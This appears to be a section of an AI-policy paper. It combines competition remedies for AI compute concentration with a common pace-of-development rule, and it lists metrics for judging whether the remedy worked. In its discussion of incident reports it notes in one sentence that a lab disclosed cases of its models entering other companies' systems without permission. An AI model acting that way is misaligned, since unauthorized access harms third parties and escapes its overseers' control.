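### Pairing dispersal with a common rule

A competition remedy can stop a few companies from deciding who gets compute, but it may add competitors to a race. A common rule on the pace of AI development removes much of the reason to race without making power less concentrated. Someone who fears both concentration and racing therefore has reason to want both measures.

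How well they combine depends on how strict the rule is. With three labs, Gan's best common rule brings the probability of catastrophe down to 5.8 percent. Suppose a remedy doubles the number of labs, and each new lab brings as much danger as an existing one. Under the same rule the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.058)² = 0.11, or 11 percent.

That is a real drawback, but it is small compared with the 75 percent for three labs that race. A weaker rule, which delays powerful AI by at most a year, gives 47 percent with three labs and 72 percent with six, so the new labs would cancel nearly all the benefit. A weak speed limit is therefore a poor reason to approve a remedy that adds several frontier labs.

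An authority could put the remedy into effect in stages. Switching rules, limits on information sharing and bans on exclusivity add few developers, so they need not wait for a common rule. Measures that the authority expects to create new frontier labs could start once that rule is in force. But a dominant firm would then have a reason to lobby against the rule, to postpone its own break-up. The order should set a deadline for the authority to decide whether the later stage goes ahead, even if there is still no rule.

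### What to measure afterwards

| Measure | Reading that would show failure |
|---|---|
| Shares of AI compute | The dominant firm's share has not fallen, counting long leases and chips for its own use |
| New frontier developers | None, if the remedy was meant to add rivals, or more than the forecast while no common rule is in force |
| Time between the end of training and release | The typical gap shrinks although labs run no fewer tests and the tests take as long as before |
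| Safety staff and compute | Their share of the total falls at the labs that the remedy affects |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents grow faster than use, or outsiders discover more of them before the labs do |

The authority should fix its definitions, including what counts as a frontier lab, before the remedy begins. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), while Goldstein and Salib counted about four. Someone who switched from the second count to the first could report a new competitor when none had entered the market. A workable definition might be any developer whose best model matches the leader's score from six months earlier on a fixed set of tests.

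A rise in incident reports can reflect more careful monitoring. Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which its models had entered other companies' systems without permission, and a lab that looked less carefully might have reported none. The table therefore includes who found each incident and how serious it was. Safety staffing figures can also mislead, because a lab can change them by renaming a team. The accord's outside auditors could check such figures, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

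Labs don't routinely publish the other figures either. The FTC could demand them under section 6(b), the power it used to study the cloud partnerships, and it should ask every frontier lab, including those outside the remedy. Even then, if five labs each released three major models a year, there would be only 15 gaps between training and release to measure. One launch delayed by five months would raise the average gap by ten days, so the median would be a steadier measure.

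Showing that the remedy caused a change would be harder still. A comparison with labs outside the remedy, similar to the comparisons in the AT&T studies, could understate the harm, because in a race a new competitor may push every lab to hurry, including the labs used for comparison. The forecast made before the remedy began is therefore an essential second check.

The order should also specify what the authority will do if the results are poor. If compute shares haven't moved, the authority could extend the remedy to chips that a company keeps for its own use. If the gap before release is shrinking, it could suspend any stage that would add more labs. It can repeal a neutrality duty within months but would struggle to reunite a divided cloud company.
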